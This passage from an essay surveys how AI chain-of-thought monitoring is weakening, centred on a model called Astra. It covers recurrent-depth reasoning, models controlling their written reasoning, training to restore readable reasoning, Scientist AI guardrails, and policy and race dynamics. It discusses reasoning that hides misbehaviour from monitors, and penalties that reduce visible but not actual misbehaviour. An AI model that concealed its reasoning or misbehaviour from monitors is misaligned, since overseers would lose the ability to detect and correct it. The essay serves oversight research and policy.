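Astra can also do more without written steps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that without them it can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives five to nine minutes as the figure expected from the model's general ability. AISI warned that its estimate may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training.

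Part of Astra's architecture is also new. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, the technique behind looped models. Kahn explains that this makes the model cheaper to run but means that some of its reasoning is not in natural language. Astra, a leading model, still writes out a chain of thought. OpenAI replied that it had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. It attributes the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to the architecture or training pressure.

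*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability explains much of the decline but not all of it, because the drop is too large. Its author would prefer OpenAI to be at fault, since a company can correct a mistake. If capability is the whole cause, the essay argues, monitoring is unlikely to remain useful for another year unless researchers improve it.

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined several causes separately. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning. Better text prediction in pre-training and some changes to the architecture let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI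 concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through this reasoning as it scales them up.

This supports OpenAI's claim that the problem doesn't depend on architecture, although it confirms that architecture can contribute. It also suggests that the condition will be hard to preserve, because pre-training aims to improve prediction. A company can give up recurrent depth and lose some efficiency, but to stop its models from doing more without written steps, it might have to stop improving them, which is a far higher safety tax. OpenAI's pre-training has recently improved much faster than before, so the condition may also be weakening faster than people expected when they began to rely on it.

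Researchers outside OpenAI have also found a decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight of AI might change. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

A weaker monitor also makes other safety evidence less reliable. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the key evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading its chain of thought. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less visible misbehaviour, and the Google run shows that actual and visible misbehaviour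 can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's monitors also see actions, and monitors that see only actions reportedly work better on Astra than on earlier models. Developers therefore keep some protection if the chain of thought stops being useful, but actions reveal less about why a model did something.

### Can training bring readable reasoning back?

If progress wears the condition away, developers might repair it deliberately. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tests an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, roughly

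uncertainty about the output given the prompt − uncertainty given the prompt and the reasoning.

If a prompt leaves two outputs equally likely, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reader can predict the output with 90% confidence after seeing the reasoning, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits. Reasoning that added no information about the output would score zero.

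This training uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model gets no direct reward for looking innocent. That is the main difference from the penalty in Google's run. The researchers had made the reasoning of three models harder to monitor in different ways, and the training improved all three. In models they hadn't altered in this way, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

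The paper's conclusion separates three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may leave out the relevant information, it may present it in a form nobody understands, or the monitor may misread something clearly stated. The paper treats missing information as the most urgent problem, because no improvement to the monitor can recover what the text doesn't contain. The paper's training method addresses that problem most directly. But reasoning can predict an output without revealing the motive, and the gains may not last. To use the method, a company would also have to break its own rule against training the reasoning, in the hope that this kind of training pressure is harmless.

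*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what else developers would need before they could base a safety case on this method. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One option is to train a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text that a monitor can check. Developers would also need to test what a model can do without written reasoning, and show that those abilities aren't enough to cause a catastrophe. The roadmap linked to prediction markets on its assumptions, so researchers could see whether other people still expected them to hold. A developer who keeps such a test or forecast up to date gets some warning before the safety case fails.

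### Scientist AI

Developers who rely on chain-of-thought monitoring try to keep a favourable feature of systems that companies already build. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead proposed building a different kind of system, Scientist AI, chosen so that a safety argument applies to it from the start.

The system has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. It doesn't pick a single favourite theory but weighs all of them:

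P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory).

Suppose someone asks whether an experiment will cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 70% chance of being right, the risk is 1%. Under another, which has a 30% chance, the risk is 40%. The combined risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%, ignoring the 30% chance that the risk is much higher.

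The safety argument also requires the system to have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that, besides training it without rewards for its effects on the world, developers could restrict it to counterfactual questions, as in the older oracle design.

Scientist AI's safety tax comes partly from developing and training a new kind of system. A company would also give up the agents its customers pay for, unless it kept them and used Scientist AI only as a guardrail that checks their actions. The guardrail's tax is smaller, mostly the computation for a second system. OpenAI already accepts a similar tax. It monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computation. A third use is research on how to build more capable AI safely, where Scientist AI would have to compete with ordinary agents that can both suggest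 experiments and run them.

Progress in 2026 has been mostly theoretical. The main result is the proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, but its rewriting step still has no finished algorithm. Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models, so nobody has measured how much performance it would lose.

In the break-even calculation, chain-of-thought monitoring starts with a high p because the leading models already write out their reasoning, but that p tends to fall. Scientist AI starts with a p near zero, and a small increase may achieve nothing. Much less has to go right if Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, because one company can attach it to its own agents without persuading the rest of the industry to change.

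Developers who build a system to fit the argument still have to protect the argument's conditions. Anyone with access to a good predictor could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry the action out and ask again. The user and the predictor together would be an agent, which the proof wouldn't cover, so the predictor's owners would have to control how people use it.

### Policies, promises and laws

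A company can protect a condition through its design choices. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, and that OpenAI also wanted to stop others from copying the model. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation about whether to show users the reasoning. They noted that users who can read it can report problems, but that a company may then want to make it look respectable, for legal reasons or to protect its reputation.

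Shared commitments are weaker than they may appear. Korbak's co-authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but they wrote as individuals and made modest requests. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. If a new architecture has no readable reasoning, the developer might consider whether to proceed, and explain its decision if it releases the model.

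The argument over Astra shows how much discretion this leaves developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". But the 2025 paper set no such limit. OpenAI published the fall in monitorability, as the paper recommended, and still released the model.

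Common tests would make promises easier to check. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI released most of the datasets it uses to measure monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends developing standards. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why they are needed. Cheng reports that it can control its written reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. Outsiders can still test only what companies make available. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its written reasoning turned off, so independent researchers can't repeat AISI's measurement.

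According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the European Union's code of practice now turns the reporting that Korbak and colleagues requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A duty to report gives regulators early notice, but a company can report a decline and carry on. Pachocki would go further and require developers to meet safety standards before they continue to scale their models. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues from a legal perspective that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

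### How competition weakens these protections

Recurrent depth appealed to OpenAI because it saves computation, when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If rivals copy and extend the technique, companies could end up with models whose reasoning is completely opaque.

A small example shows why good intentions may not prevent this. Suppose five companies can each gain 3 units of profit by switching to a cheaper design that nobody can monitor. Each switch also costs all five companies 1 unit apiece, because it makes a disaster more likely. A company that switches gains 3 − 1 = 2 units, whatever the others do. If all five switch, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2 units, so all would have been better off keeping the old design. A penalty of more than 2 units would make switching unprofitable.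 The case for a penalty is stronger than the example suggests, because the public would bear much of the harm from a disaster and the companies' calculations leave that out.

Companies may also switch because they think others already have. *Astra is hard to monitor* warns that exaggerated beliefs about Astra could start a race to the bottom even if OpenAI has used recurrent depth only sparingly. Prompt, credible information about a new architecture could therefore help prevent such a race. When the reports appeared, OpenAI said it would share more details later, which left its competitors to guess.

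Pachocki has warned against such a race too, and expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until shared standards exist. But he thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI built by others. A company that agrees will find it hard to give up a more capable design just because the model's reasoning is harder to read.

A rule or law that unconditionally protected today's form of readable chain of thought could block a better alignment method, including one that depends on a different kind of system. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible that rewarding good reasoning steps could make models much better aligned, even if their reasoning became somewhat less revealing. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. The Frontier Model Forum also says that other considerations may override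 the case for preserving monitorability.

Regulators could instead require developers to show that they can detect a given share of serious misbehaviour, and let them choose how. A company whose model has readable reasoning could meet the standard by monitoring that reasoning, while a company with an opaque model would need another method that works equally well. But the share detected is hard to measure. OpenAI calls its own two measures of monitorability imperfect, and a test for every kind of model would also have to catch misbehaviour that no monitor has encountered before.
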